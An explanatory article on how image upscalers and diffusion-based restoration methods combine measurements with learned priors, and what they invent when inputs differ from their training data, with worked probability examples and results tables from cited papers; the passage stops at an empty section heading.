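# What image models add when the input is unlike their training data

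## Priors, measurements and unfamiliar inputs

An image model is a program that produces or repairs pictures using patterns learned from a large collection of examples. Some image models generate a picture from a written prompt, while others restore a damaged or incomplete picture. The most familiar of the second kind are upscalers, which estimate a high-resolution image from a low-resolution one, a task called super-resolution.

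*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes a face upscaler that can turn a picture of 16 by 16 pixels into a sharp portrait of 1,024 by 1,024. Each input pixel corresponds to 4,096 output pixels. The input is too small to record the fine detail in the portrait's eyes, lips and hair, so that detail comes from a face generator that other researchers had trained on photographs from Flickr. The upscaler searches the faces this generator can produce for one that matches the small picture when shrunk. Searches that start from different random points end at different faces, and the paper shows a set of visibly different people who all shrink to the same small picture.

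The input still constrains the result. In one example, two dark diagonal pixels in the small picture became a messy patch of hair in the large one, because any matching face had to include something that would produce those pixels.

### What the measurement settles

The standard mathematical description of this situation starts with the true image, x, which nobody has. What the upscaler receives is the measurement, y, an incomplete or degraded version of x. The process that turns the full image into the measurement is the forward operator, A:

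y = A(x) + noise

In upscaling, A shrinks the picture. In inpainting, which fills in missing pixels, A deletes the pixels under a mask. In colourising an old photograph, A replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with a single grey value.

The likelihood, p(y|x), is how probable the measurement y is if x is the true image. Anyone who knows the forward operator A and how the noise behaves can calculate it by shrinking the candidate image and comparing the result with y. The likelihood is high if the two differ by no more than the noise would explain. Under the definitions in *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025), once the forward operator and the noise are fixed, the only modelling choice left is which images count as probable before the measurement is taken into account.

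The likelihood leaves a great deal undecided, as a block of four pixels shows. Suppose the forward operator averages the four into one, and the measurement is 25. The block may have been flat, with all four pixels at 25, or it may have contained an edge (0, 0, 50 and 50) or some texture (10, 40, 20 and 30). Adding any four numbers that sum to zero leaves the average unchanged. Changes of this kind, which alter the image but not its noiseless measurement, make up the null space of the forward operator. Four pixels can vary in four independent ways; the average determines one of them, and the null space contains the other three. If PULSE's 64-fold shrinking were plain averaging (it is slightly more elaborate), the null space would contain 4,095 of every 4,096 independent ways the pixels can vary.

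*Zero-Shot Image Restoration Using Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2022) bases a restoration method on this split. The method treats an image as the sum of two parts. In the four-pixel case, the first part is the flat block of 25s, which the measurement supplies, and the second is each pixel's deviation from 25, which lies in the null space. The method calculates the first part and uses a generative model to fill in the second. When there is no noise, the result shrinks back to exactly the right measurement whatever the model fills in, so an upscaler's output can agree perfectly with its input even if every detail it added is wrong.

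### Bayes' rule for images

A model uses its prior, p(x), to choose among the images that fit the measurements. The prior is the set of probabilities that the model implicitly gives to images before it receives any particular input. These are high for images that resemble its training data and close to zero for static. *Image Modeling* (Tekalp, 2026) gives the example of a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with a random colour in each, which will almost surely look like nothing at all. Natural images are a tiny fraction of the possible pixel grids, and the prior describes that fraction.

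Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihood:

p(x|y) ∝ p(y|x) p(x)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probabilities of possible images given the measurement. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the missing factor is the same for every x and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

Now take two images, x₁ and x₂, that differ only by a null-space change. They have the same likelihood, which therefore cancels when one divides their posteriors:

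p(x₁|y) / p(x₂|y) = p(x₁) / p(x₂)

Within the null space, the prior alone determines the result. Whether the four-pixel block becomes an edge or a flat patch depends on which was more common in similar surroundings in the model's training images. Outside the null space, the result is a compromise between the measurements and the prior, and the prior has more influence as the noise grows.

### How a generator holds a prior

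Early restoration work used handwritten priors, such as a formula that penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Current systems learn their priors, and two designs are common in the literature.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a random code, a list of a few hundred numbers, into an image. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and its outputs provide the training signal for the generator. After training, a new code produces a new image. PULSE generates faces with a GAN called StyleGAN and searches over its codes. A GAN's prior is implicit in how often each kind of image appears when the codes are random. As Tekalp points out, a GAN provides no way to look up the probability of a given image.

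A diffusion model turns random noise into an image by repeatedly applying a denoiser, a network that estimates a clean image from a noisy one. To train the denoiser, engineers add random noise of varying strength to clean images and adjust the network until its estimates of the noise (or, equivalently, of the clean images) are as accurate as possible on average. To generate an image, they start with pure noise, have the denoiser estimate the clean image, move a small part of the way towards that estimate, usually add a little fresh noise, and repeat. Large shapes settle in the early steps, and fine detail settles in the last ones.

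Nobody in this procedure asks the network for probabilities, so it is not obvious that it contains a prior. The link is a result known as Tweedie's formula. Let x₀ be the clean image and xₜ the same image after the addition of Gaussian noise with variance σ². Then

E[x₀|xₜ] = xₜ + σ² ∇ log p(xₜ)

The left-hand side is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability given the noisy image. A denoiser with the smallest possible squared error returns this average. The score, ∇ log p(xₜ), is the direction in which a small change to the pixels increases the log-probability of the noisy image fastest.

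*Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser* (Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2020) traces the result for Gaussian noise to a 1961 paper by Miyasawa and gives a short proof. It starts by writing the density of noisy images as the prior blurred by the noise: p(xₜ) = ∫ g(xₜ − x₀) p(x₀) dx₀, where g is the Gaussian bell curve. Differentiating g produces a factor of (x₀ − xₜ)/σ². Multiplying by σ² and dividing by p(xₜ) turns the integral into an average over the clean images compatible with xₜ, which gives E[x₀|xₜ] − xₜ = σ² ∇ log p(xₜ).

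The correction that an ideal denoiser makes to a picture points towards more probable pictures, and its size shows how steeply the probability rises. The corrections from all starting points determine the probability of every picture up to a constant, so a network that removes noise well must have learned what images look like. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli demonstrated this with a denoiser they had trained on photographic patches of 40 by 40 pixels. When they applied its corrections repeatedly to random noise, contours, junctions and shading appeared, typically within 40 rounds if they injected no further noise. With a constraint that kept the result consistent with a measurement, the same network filled in missing pixels, sharpened blurred pictures and upscaled small ones without retraining.

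### Three answers from one posterior

A posterior assigns probabilities to a range of possible images, but a user generally wants only one. Three common ways to produce it are to average the images, take the most probable one, or draw one at random, which is called posterior sampling. These methods can give very different-looking results.

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, illustrate this with a problem much smaller than an image. An unknown number is −1, 0 or 1, and the measurement adds Gaussian noise of variance 1. Suppose −1 and 1 each have a prior probability of 0.45, 0 has the remaining 0.1, and the measurement is 0.3. Bayes' rule gives 1 a posterior probability of about 55%, −1 about 30% and 0 about 15%. The average is about 0.25, which the number can never be. The most probable value is 1. With these priors, the most probable value is never 0, whatever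 the measurement, even though the number is 0 a tenth of the time. Over many measurements, random draws from the posterior return each value as often as it occurs, but they are further from the truth on average.

When noise is removed from an image, the average of the possible originals can be very different from the most probable one. Blau and Michaeli assembled images from small handwritten digits, with one blank for every ten digits, then added noise and removed it. The averages were blurred. The most probable images filled up with blanks as the noise increased, because the blanks are all identical, which makes the blank by far the most common single picture in the set. The average and the most probable image coincide when the posterior is bell-shaped, and *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) states that they often do.

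Many upscalers produce soft images because they average over possible images. Menon and colleagues show that the ideal output of a network trained to minimise squared error is the weighted average of all realistic images that shrink to the input. If an eyelash could be in many positions, averaging them produces a smudge. Posterior samples are sharper, but they scored worse on pixel-by-pixel accuracy in the experiments in *Posterior Sampling for Image Restoration using Explicit Patch Priors* (2021).

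The most probable image is the strangest of the three. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, wrote a sampler that steers a diffusion model towards images of very high probability density. It returned blank images when it started from heavily noised pictures, cartoon-like drawings from moderately noised ones, and blurry photographs from lightly noised ones, although the training data contained no cartoons. The sampler only approximates the true maximum, but its images almost always had a higher density than ordinary samples. In high dimensions, a plain image can be more probable than any one detailed image, but there are so many more detailed images that a random draw practically never lands on a plain one. Menon and colleagues found the same effect in StyleGAN's codes. The most probable code is all zeros, but nearly all random codes lie close to the surface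 of a sphere around it, so PULSE has to keep its search near that surface to get realistic faces.

PULSE's output is closest to a random draw from the posterior. It returns one of many matching faces, but it isn't guaranteed to find each face in proportion to its posterior probability.

### What the word "prior" covers

Many upscalers have no separate generator. Wang and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to collect pairs of degraded and original images and train a single network to turn the degraded image into the original. The program contains neither A nor p(x). But if training with squared error succeeded perfectly, the network would return the posterior average for the kind of pairs it was trained on. It would behave as if it combined a likelihood with a prior, so researchers say it has an implicit prior.

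It is useful but imprecise to say that a network trained directly from input to output has a prior. In Bayes' rule, the prior p(x) describes images alone, so one can keep it and change the forward operator. Such a network has no separate prior to keep. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli write that implicit priors of this kind arise from the training data, the architecture, the optimisation algorithm and any penalty terms together, and are "intertwined with the task" the network was trained for.

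Even a denoiser fits the description only approximately. Tweedie's formula concerns the density of noisy images, which is a blurred copy of the prior, and it assumes a perfect denoiser. The slopes of a probability distribution must satisfy a symmetry condition, and Tekalp reports a proof by Reehorst and Schniter that practical denoisers violate it, so no distribution has exactly the slopes they follow. According to the analysis in *The Prior-Force Family of Implicit Denoiser Priors* (2026), two standard families of restoration methods extract different prior terms from the same denoiser, and the noise level at which a method runs the denoiser is itself part of the prior.

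These gaps may matter little for pictures that resemble the training data. They matter more for an out-of-distribution input, one that is very improbable given the training data. The argument that the output is a posterior average or sample depends on training examples near the input, and in this case there were few or none.

### Three ways for an input to be unfamiliar

If the scene is new, such as an abstract shape, but someone photographs and shrinks it in the ordinary way, an upscaler has the correct likelihood and the wrong prior. A is what the system assumes, but p(x) gives the true image almost no probability. Wang and Bouman (2026), in *When the Prior Is Wrong*, study a scientific case, pictures of the black hole M87* that rely on a prior learned from physical simulations. They widened the prior to allow an extra compact patch of light and tested how strongly the telescope data supported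 it. For two days of observations in April 2017, the support was stronger than in most simulated data that fitted the original prior. When they allowed the ring to be elliptical instead, the result was inconclusive, because data can reveal an error in the prior only if the measurements are sensitive to it, and the telescope measurements are not very sensitive to that change.

The degradation may be new, in which case the system's assumption about A fails. Menon and colleagues tested PULSE, which assumes plain shrinking, on faces that they had shrunk and also blurred or covered with noise. The output approximately matched the clean small picture, without the added damage, because no realistic face shrinks to a speckled one. This is useful when the speckles are damage, but pixel art is a harder case. The artist placed each square on purpose and did not shrink a detailed photograph, so a system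 that treats the squares as the remains of one is solving for an x that does not exist. A pixelated game character is usually unfamiliar as a scene too, with proportions that no photographed person has.

The instruction may also be new, as when someone types a meaningless string of letters into a text-to-image generator. The prompt takes the place of the measurement, and the counterpart of the likelihood is the probability that a person would describe a given image in those words. Tekalp stresses that in restoration, physics supplies the likelihood of a blurred photograph, whereas no equation connects a sentence to a picture, so the model has to learn the connection from captioned examples. Both terms in Bayes' rule are therefore learned. Because nobody captions a picture with a meaningless string, the model has to extrapolate the term that should tie the picture to the request.

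## When the input decides the output and when the prior does

In restoration, engineers usually know the forward operator. A patch of four pixels can show when the prior decides the output and when the measurement does. Suppose the patch is either flat grey, with every pixel at 0.5, or striped, with pixels at 0, 1, 0 and 1. Grey patches are much more common in the training images, so the prior odds are 99 to 1 for grey.

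A camera that records only the average of the four pixels will read about 0.5 in both cases. The likelihoods are equal, so the odds stay at 99 to 1. A less noisy camera would not help, because the two patches differ only by a null-space change.

The camera now also reads the second pixel on its own, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the reading is 0.9. That is one standard deviation from the true value if the patch is striped (1) and four if it is grey (0.5). The likelihood of an error of k standard deviations is proportional to exp(−k²/2), so the likelihood ratio in favour of stripes is exp(−0.5)/exp(−8) = exp(7.5), or about 1,800. This one reading therefore shifts the odds from 99 to 1 against stripes to about 18 to 1 in favour.

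If the noise were 0.4 instead of 0.1, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.6 and grey would stay ahead by about 62 to 1. Grey would also stay ahead, by about 550 to 1, if the reading of 0.9 had the original noise of 0.1 but stripes were a million times rarer than grey in the training images. A second, equally good reading of another pixel would then put stripes ahead by about 3 to 1. The prior enters the calculation only once, while each independent reading on which the two patches differ multiplies the odds again. But if the prior gives stripes a probability of exactly zero, no number of readings can change it.

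### Diffusion posterior sampling

There are too many possible images to compare one by one like this, so a restoration method has to find a probable image some other way. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of the most popular methods, usually called DPS. It uses a trained diffusion model without changing it, and adjusts each denoising step so that the image better fits the measurement.

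The derivation applies Bayes' rule at every noise level. In the form that Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give in *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems*, it is

∇ log p(xₜ|y) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(y|xₜ)

The left-hand side is the direction in which to change the noisy image xₜ so that it becomes more probable given the measurement. The first term on the right is the score, which the denoiser supplies through Tweedie's formula. The last term is harder to get. The measurement y depends on the clean image, and many clean images could lie behind the same noisy one, so the exact p(y|xₜ) is an average of the likelihood over all of them. DPS replaces this average with the likelihood of a single image, the denoiser's current estimate. One step then goes as follows:

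1. The denoiser estimates the clean image from the current noisy one.
2. The program applies the forward operator to this estimate and compares the result with y.
3. The program works backwards through the forward operator and the denoiser to find the small change to the noisy image that would reduce the squared error fastest.
4. It takes the usual denoising step, adds a change in that direction, and starts again with a slightly less noisy image. A full run typically has 500 or 1,000 steps.

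The calculation in step 3 passes through the denoiser, so an error in one pixel leads to corrections in others. In the four-pixel example, the reading of 0.9 raises the second pixel. It also raises the fourth and lowers the first and third, because those values occur together in the training images.

The approximation is inaccurate in the early steps. When xₜ is pure noise, the denoiser's best estimate is the prior average, 99% grey and 1% stripes, which puts the second pixel at 0.505. The reading of 0.9 is nearly four standard deviations from that. The exact likelihood, averaged over the two patches, is about 16 times higher than the likelihood of this average patch, and nearly all of the exact value comes from the 1% chance of stripes. The discrepancy disappears once the estimate matches one of the two patches.

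### Searching for the starting noise

In *DMPlug*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticise methods that alternate between denoising an image and moving it towards the measurement. Each step disturbs the result of the other, so the final image may neither look natural nor fit the measurement. In their test with a nonlinear blur and no noise, leading methods of this type failed to find an image that reproduced the measurement.

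Their alternative leaves the denoising alone and changes only the noise it starts from. Some samplers add no fresh noise along the way, so the same starting noise z always leads to the same image. The entire chain of denoising steps is then a single function, R(z), and restoration becomes a search for the z that minimises

‖y − A(R(z))‖²

The program generates an image from a random z, applies the forward operator, computes how the error depends on z, and adjusts z. It repeats this hundreds of times. PULSE does the same search over the codes of a GAN, whereas here the generator is a diffusion model. DPS instead runs the denoising process once and uses the measurement to adjust the image at every step.

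The search uses a lot of memory because each adjustment requires a calculation back through every denoising step. Wang and Zhang's team therefore cut the chain to three steps, which is too few to generate good pictures from random noise. The search can also overfit. The starting noise contains as many numbers as the image, so a long search begins to reproduce the noise in the measurement, and the picture gets worse after reaching its best point. The program has to stop near that point without the true image to compare with.

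### Faces from a bedroom generator

In *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used this kind of search to test how much the training images matter. They took three diffusion models, one trained on faces, one on bedrooms and one on churches, and used each to restore pictures of all three kinds, with 100 test images per setting. Each model ran for only three denoising steps. The search kept z at the length that random noise typically has, and used some held-back measured values to decide when to stop.

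When the bedroom generator restores a face with most of its pixels missing, the first picture is a rough bedroom, with straight edges and box-like shapes. As the search continues, the boxes fade and a recognisable, accurate face replaces them. The generator can evidently produce images very unlike its usual samples, provided the measurement leads the search to the right starting noise.

Jia and colleagues compared these results with those of DPS, which they ran with a 1,000-step model trained on the same kind of picture as the target. The table gives two scores for each setting. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures pixel accuracy in decibels. Higher is better, and each extra decibel corresponds to about a fifth less squared error. LPIPS is meant to track visible differences by comparing features that a trained network extracts from the restored and the true image. Lower is better. In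 the inpainting task, a random 70% of the pixels were missing.

| Task | Method and training images | Faces (PSNR / LPIPS) | Bedrooms (PSNR / LPIPS) | Churches (PSNR / LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainting | DPS, same kind as target | 31.98 / 0.14 | 27.97 / 0.23 | 24.15 / 0.25 |
| Inpainting | Search, faces | 33.78 / 0.15 | 27.78 / 0.27 | 23.56 / 0.36 |
| Inpainting | Search, bedrooms | 32.76 / 0.17 | 28.88 / 0.20 | 24.22 / 0.28 |
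| Inpainting | Search, churches | 32.62 / 0.16 | 28.66 / 0.21 | 24.93 / 0.23 |
| 4× upscaling | DPS, same kind as target | 26.82 / 0.22 | 22.95 / 0.39 | 20.28 / 0.36 |
| 4× upscaling | Search, faces | 31.27 / 0.18 | 25.88 / 0.35 | 22.68 / 0.41 |
| 4× upscaling | Search, bedrooms | 30.34 / 0.22 | 26.59 / 0.25 | 22.86 / 0.33 |
| 4× upscaling | Search, churches | 30.10 / 0.22 | 26.30 / 0.27 | 23.09 / 0.27 |

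In the headline result, a three-step bedroom generator filled in faces more accurately than DPS did with a full face model (32.76 dB against 31.98), but this comparison changes both the solver and the prior. The rows that use the search show the effect of the prior alone. On incomplete faces, the bedroom generator scored 1.0 dB below the face generator and the church generator 1.2 dB below it, or roughly 26% and 31% more squared error. The largest loss in the table is 1.4 dB, for the face generator on incomplete churches. The bedroom and church generators are better substitutes for each other than the face generator is for either.

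The mismatch looks more serious when measured by LPIPS, which rises from 0.23 with the church generator to 0.36 with the face generator on incomplete churches. A plausible reason is that PSNR depends mostly on the accuracy of broad areas of colour, which the surviving pixels largely determine, while LPIPS is more sensitive to texture, which depends more on the prior.

Comparing the two methods when both use training images that match the target shows the effect of the solver. The search then beats DPS by 0.8 to 1.8 dB in inpainting and by 2.8 to 4.5 dB in upscaling. In upscaling, changing the solver gains much more than changing the prior loses, so the bedroom generator's win over DPS there is little evidence about priors. DPS is also at a disadvantage on pixel accuracy, as posterior samples generally are. *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems* (2026) points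 out that DPS is meant to draw such samples, although many researchers treat a single one as the reconstruction.

Other results from the same experiments narrow the gap. A newer solver called DAPS reached 30.21 dB on upscaled faces, almost matching the bedroom generator's 30.34 dB. A single run of the search used 1.5 to 3 times as much computation as a run of DPS. When Jia and colleagues tested the search and DPS on incomplete faces, using a face model and about 1,000 runs of the denoising network for each, DPS scored slightly higher, at 32.27 dB against 31.86 dB. With three times as much computation, the search improved to 34.13 dB, while taking the best of three DPS runs hardly helped.

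They also tested DPS itself with the wrong models, though only on a nonlinear blur. Its score on faces fell from 24.88 dB to 23.57 with the bedroom model and 22.38 with the church model. On bedrooms and churches, the wrong model lowered the score by about half a decibel at most, but LPIPS got clearly worse every time. The search lost only about 0.5 to 0.6 dB on faces in the same task. Both methods therefore tolerate a mismatched prior to some extent, and how much depends on the solver as well as the pictures.

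### How measurements can override the prior

To explain the successes, Jia and colleagues analyse a simplified prior. It consists of M prototype images, each with a weight and a small Gaussian cloud of variations around it. Switching from a bedroom prior to a face prior changes the weights but leaves the prototypes the same. Each prototype gets a score, which is half the squared difference between y and the measurement it predicts, scaled by the expected variation. A low score means a good fit. For a linear forward operator, they prove that

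P(J ≠ j*) ≤ C M exp(−δm)

Here j* is the prototype with the lowest score and J is a prototype drawn from the posterior, so the left-hand side is the probability that J is not the best fit. No prototype has more than C times the weight of another. M is the number of prototypes and m is the number of measured values. The gap δ is the smallest allowed difference between the best and second-best scores, divided by m.

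The four-pixel example fits this formula if each patch counts as a prototype with a negligible cloud around it. The single pixel reading is the informative measurement, so C = 99, M = 2, m = 1 and δ = 7.5. The bound is 0.11, and the actual probability of grey is about 0.05.

The prior affects the bound only through the multiplier C, while the number of measurements is in the exponent. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 values. Random inpainting with 70% of the pixels missing leaves about 60,000 of those values, but an upscaler that enlarges a picture 16 times in each direction to reach that size starts with only 16 × 16 × 3 = 768. If δ is 0.01 in both cases, the exponential factor with 60,000 values is e⁻⁶⁰⁰, small enough to outweigh even a C of 10²⁰⁰. With 768 values, the factor is about 1/2,200, so the bound is useless once C times M exceeds 2,200.

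The assumption about C is strong for out-of-distribution inputs. A model trained on bedrooms may give faces an extremely small probability, and if that probability is zero, no finite C exists and the theorem does not apply. The theorem also does not guarantee that the best-fitting prototype is the true image. If no prototype is close to the true image, the posterior concentrates on whichever one fits best.

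The evidence for a sizeable δ is also limited. Jia and colleagues took 100 incomplete pictures from each collection and compared their surviving pixels with the same pixels in every picture of that collection. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, the second-best match had a larger squared error than the best match, by an average of 0.22 to 0.28 per value and never by less than 0.09. But the test only compared different photographs. An inpainting program also has to choose between versions of one photograph that differ only in the missing pixels, and for those the gap is zero. The test therefore helps to explain why the output shows the right person, but not why the missing pixels come out right.

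### What a bedroom prior and a face prior have in common

Jia and colleagues point to the local structure that photographs share to explain how the models fill in missing pixels. They generated 100 images with each of four setups, using the face or bedroom model with three or 20 denoising steps, and measured how strongly pixel values correlate at different distances. Across the four setups, correlations were 0.96 to 0.98 between neighbouring pixels, 0.74 to 0.81 at a distance of eight pixels, and 0.27 to 0.35 at 32 pixels. Changing the subject of the training images made no more difference than changing the number of steps. When a random 70% of pixels are missing, most gaps have a surviving pixel close by, so a rule about how colours vary over short distances helps a lot in filling them.

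The paper also reports a correlation of 0.9987 between the curve for the three-step bedroom model and the one for the 20-step face model, but any two smoothly falling curves correlate strongly. For example, two exponential curves, one falling twice as fast as the other, have a correlation of 0.995 over the same range of distances. The measure also does not capture much of what makes a texture recognisable, such as whether an edge is sharp or where it leads. The similarity supports the explanation but does not show that these correlations made the restorations work.

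Jia and colleagues also ran an existing method whose generator is a network with random, frozen weights. It filled in faces at 29.09 dB, well below the church generator's 32.62 dB. Training on photographs of churches evidently helps with faces, although the two methods also differ in design.

Local structure may transfer less well between scientific images. In a simulated black hole imaging task, DPS scored 26.15 dB with a matching prior and 18.06 dB with a prior from an unrelated scattering problem. The search's score fell from 24.15 to 20.10 dB. These losses of four to eight decibels are several times larger than those between faces, bedrooms and churches. Those three are all ordinary photographs, so the small losses between them are poor evidence about inputs that are not photographs, such as pixelated game characters.

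### Large holes, tiny pictures and heavy noise

Jia and colleagues next looked for conditions in which the wrong prior decides the output. They cut a square hole in pictures of churches and filled it with the three-step search, using either the church generator or the face generator. When the hole was 30% as wide and as high as the picture, the church generator scored 25.28 dB and the face generator 22.42 dB. At 60%, they scored 17.27 and 15.35 dB, while DPS with a full church model scored 17.72 dB. In the example they show, the face generator filled the hole in the church with something that resembled a face.

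This failure comes from where the measurements are, not how many there are. A hole spanning 60% of the image's width and height removes 36% of the pixels and leaves about 126,000 values, more than twice as many as remain in the random inpainting task. But none of these values is inside the hole, so images that differ only there fit the measurements equally well, and δ between them is zero. The pixels around the hole constrain a narrow border inside it. The middle depends on the prior, and a face prior favours parts of faces.

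Face-like structures also appeared when the face generator upscaled images of churches by a factor of 16. All the methods did badly on this task, though DPS with its full church model produced better-looking pictures than the three-step generators.

Noise has a similar effect even when the number of surviving pixels stays the same, because each reading carries less information, as in the four-pixel example with a noise of 0.4. In random inpainting of faces, the church generator scored below the face generator by 1.2 dB at a noise level of 0.01, 2.0 dB at 0.2 and 3.6 dB at 1.0. At the highest level, DPS with the full face model scored 22.42 dB, compared with 20.52 for the face generator and 16.88 for the church generator.

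### Priors made of patches

One way to stop a model from putting whole faces or rooms where they don't belong is to train it on pieces too small to contain them. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Patch-Based Diffusion Models Beat Whole-Image Models for Mismatched Distribution Inverse Problems*. They trained diffusion models on synthetic pictures of randomly placed ellipses, using whole pictures for some models and patches of 64 by 64 pixels for others. They then used the models to restore medical CT scans and photographs of faces.

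The patch model calculates an image's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its patches. Each patch's probability depends on its contents and its position in the image, but not on the other patches. At every denoising step, the program divides the image along a grid with a random offset, so the seams move. Working with patches helps with unfamiliar images because small pieces vary less than whole images. A picture of ellipses doesn't look like a face, but both can contain a smooth area bounded by a curve.

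The table shows PSNR in decibels, averaged over ten test images. The first column of results is for a method that uses BM3D, a hand-designed, general-purpose denoiser that needs no training images. "Refitted" means the program also adjusted the network to the measurement while restoring the image.

| Task | BM3D | Whole-image model, ellipses | Patch model, ellipses | Patch model, ellipses, refitted | Patch model, correct training images |
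|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT from 20 directions | 30.20 | 28.11 | 27.44 | 33.77 | 34.02 |
| CT from 60 directions | 36.75 | 33.10 | 33.97 | 41.45 | 41.70 |
| Deblurring faces | 28.98 | 25.85 | 26.77 | 30.34 | 30.12 |
| 4× upscaling of faces | 27.29 | 25.65 | 26.12 | 28.10 | 28.49 |

Without refitting, the patch model beats the whole-image model by 0.5 to 0.9 dB in three of the tasks. It loses by 0.7 dB in the CT task with less data, which has only 20 directions. With so few measurements, the prior has to relate distant parts of the image, and the patch model probably loses because it has no term that does this. By the same reasoning, it would be a poor choice for filling a hole much wider than a patch.

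Both ellipse models did worse than BM3D in all four tasks until Hu and colleagues refitted them. A powerful prior learned from the wrong images was less useful here than a simple one that makes fewer assumptions. The mismatch also hurt results more than in the experiments with faces and bedrooms. The patch model scored 2.4 to 7.7 dB lower when trained on ellipses than when trained on the right kind of image.

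Refitting recovered most of that loss. At intervals during the denoising, the program changes the network's weights so that its estimate of the clean image agrees better with the measurement. This improved the patch model by 2.0 to 7.5 dB, far more than switching from whole images to patches had. After both models were refitted, the patch model still beat the whole-image model by 0.6 to 1.0 dB and avoided the artefacts that the whole-image model left in CT scans. The procedure is slow, and Hu and colleagues have no proof that it converges. It also shifts the prior towards one measurement without identifying what was wrong with the prior.

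Patches also had an advantage when a few correct images were available. Hu and colleagues trained both kinds of model further on ten CT images. The whole-image model then generated groups of nearly identical pictures from different random noise, a sign that it had memorised its examples. The patch model's pictures were all different, though they had some unrealistic features. The patch model scored 0.4 to 0.8 dB higher than the whole-image model across the four restoration tasks.

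### Errors in the assumed measurement

In the cases so far, the forward operator and the noise level were correct, and more data reduced the prior's influence. If the forward operator is wrong, more data can make the output worse.

If the four-pixel patch is really striped but the camera is out of line by one pixel, the reading that the program attributes to the second pixel comes from the first. The first pixel is black, and the camera reads 0.1. The program's forward operator predicts 1 for a striped patch, so the reading is nine standard deviations from the prediction for stripes, but only four from the prediction for grey. The likelihood ratio favours grey by exp(32.5), or about 10¹⁴ to 1, even though the patch is striped. Further readings with the same misalignment would increase the probability that the program assigns to grey, the wrong answer. An upscaler that treats a hand-drawn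 game character as a shrunken photograph makes this kind of error about every pixel.

The noise model can also be wrong. Most solvers assume Gaussian noise, under which very large errors practically never happen. Suppose the patch is grey but a faulty sensor reports 0.9 for the second pixel. The calculation is the same as before and gives odds of 18 to 1 that the patch is striped.

DPS approximates a posterior, and Yang and colleagues prove that for linear problems, an error in the measurement shifts this posterior by at most a constant times the square of the error. This bound is small for small errors but grows without limit for larger ones. In their tests on inverse scattering, which recovers the inside of an object from the waves it scatters, DPS scored 26.26 dB when the noise was Gaussian, as the method assumes. The score fell to 21.53 dB when large errors were more frequent than in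 Gaussian noise, and to 19.37 dB when a few of the measurements were badly corrupted. Corrupted pixels also caused some solvers to add bright spots to restored photographs.

The proposed remedy gives less weight to measurements that disagree strongly with the current estimate. If the disagreement is r, the weight is 1/√(1 + r²/c²), where c is a threshold that the program resets at each step according to the typical disagreement. With this change, DPS scored 25.24 dB on the corrupted scattering data and lost only 0.25 dB when the noise really was Gaussian.

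This remedy can fail on unfamiliar images, because a correct reading of something rare in the training images can disagree with the estimate as much as a corrupted reading does. Down-weighting that correct reading lets the prior determine the output. In the four-pixel example, when these weights are applied to the squared errors with c at 0.1, the reading of 0.9 no longer overturns the prior, and grey stays ahead by about 20 to 1. This result is right if the sensor was faulty but wrong if the patch was striped.

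## What upscalers do with pixelated, drawn and non-photographic images

Upscalers were inventing facial detail before GANs and diffusion models existed. *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) describes a program that enlarged small, blurry faces using detail from photographs of other people. The program has no neural network, so it is easy to trace where the added detail comes from.

### Detail copied from other faces

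The program's training set contained 596 frontal photographs of 278 people. Baker and Kanade marked the eyes and the tip of the nose in each photograph by hand, then warped the pictures so these landmarks fell in the same places on a grid of 96 by 128 pixels. They also added eight slightly shifted copies of each picture.

The main test enlarged faces of 24 by 32 pixels to four times their width and height. For each pixel of the small picture, the program describes how the brightness changes around it, both at that size and in smaller copies. It then finds the training face, shrunk to the same size, with the most similar description at the same position. It copies the gradients, the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, from the full-size version of that face. The match can change from pixel to pixel, so the left eye may come from one person and the chin from another. But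 the program always copies from the same position, so the place where a left eye normally sits can only receive gradients from that part of a face.

The program then finds the image x that minimises

‖y − Ax‖² / 2σ² + ‖∇x − g‖² / 2τ²

Here ∇x stands for the gradients of x, g for the copied gradients, σ for the noise expected in the small picture, and τ for the error expected in the copied gradients. The first term measures how badly x fits the input, and the second acts as a prior. It isn't strictly a prior, because the input has already influenced which gradients were copied. Baker and Kanade justify this by dividing all possible images into classes according to the matches they would produce, and using a separate prior for each class.

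The baseline for comparison was cubic B-spline interpolation, which fits a smooth surface to the known pixels and uses no knowledge of the subject. On 100 test faces, the program had a clearly lower average error than interpolation and, with about 5,000 training samples, did worse on almost none of them. On random images, the two methods differed little. On 50 miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, the program did worse.

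The last result occurs because the program can copy gradients only from faces. Even when the input is a hillside, it finds the closest face at every position. The input keeps the average brightness of each block of pixels roughly right, but the face gradients push the pixels within each block in the wrong direction.

In *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them*, Baker and Kanade (2000) showed that requiring the output to match the input provides less useful information as magnification grows. A general preference for smooth images then gives results that are too smooth. Priors for specific kinds of picture did far better on faces and printed text. In a longer version of the paper, Baker and Kanade (2002) called this approach "recogstruction", because the program tries to recognise local features and then enhances each one accordingly.

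*Hallucinating Faces* also discusses how much a program should recognise at once. It could recognise something as small as the corner of an eye and copy its texture, or recognise the whole person and look up a stored photograph. Either way, Baker and Kanade point out, enlarging the picture adds no new information. But they expected people who saw the enlarged face to be "much more confident" about whether they had seen the person before.

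### PULSE and the Doom marine

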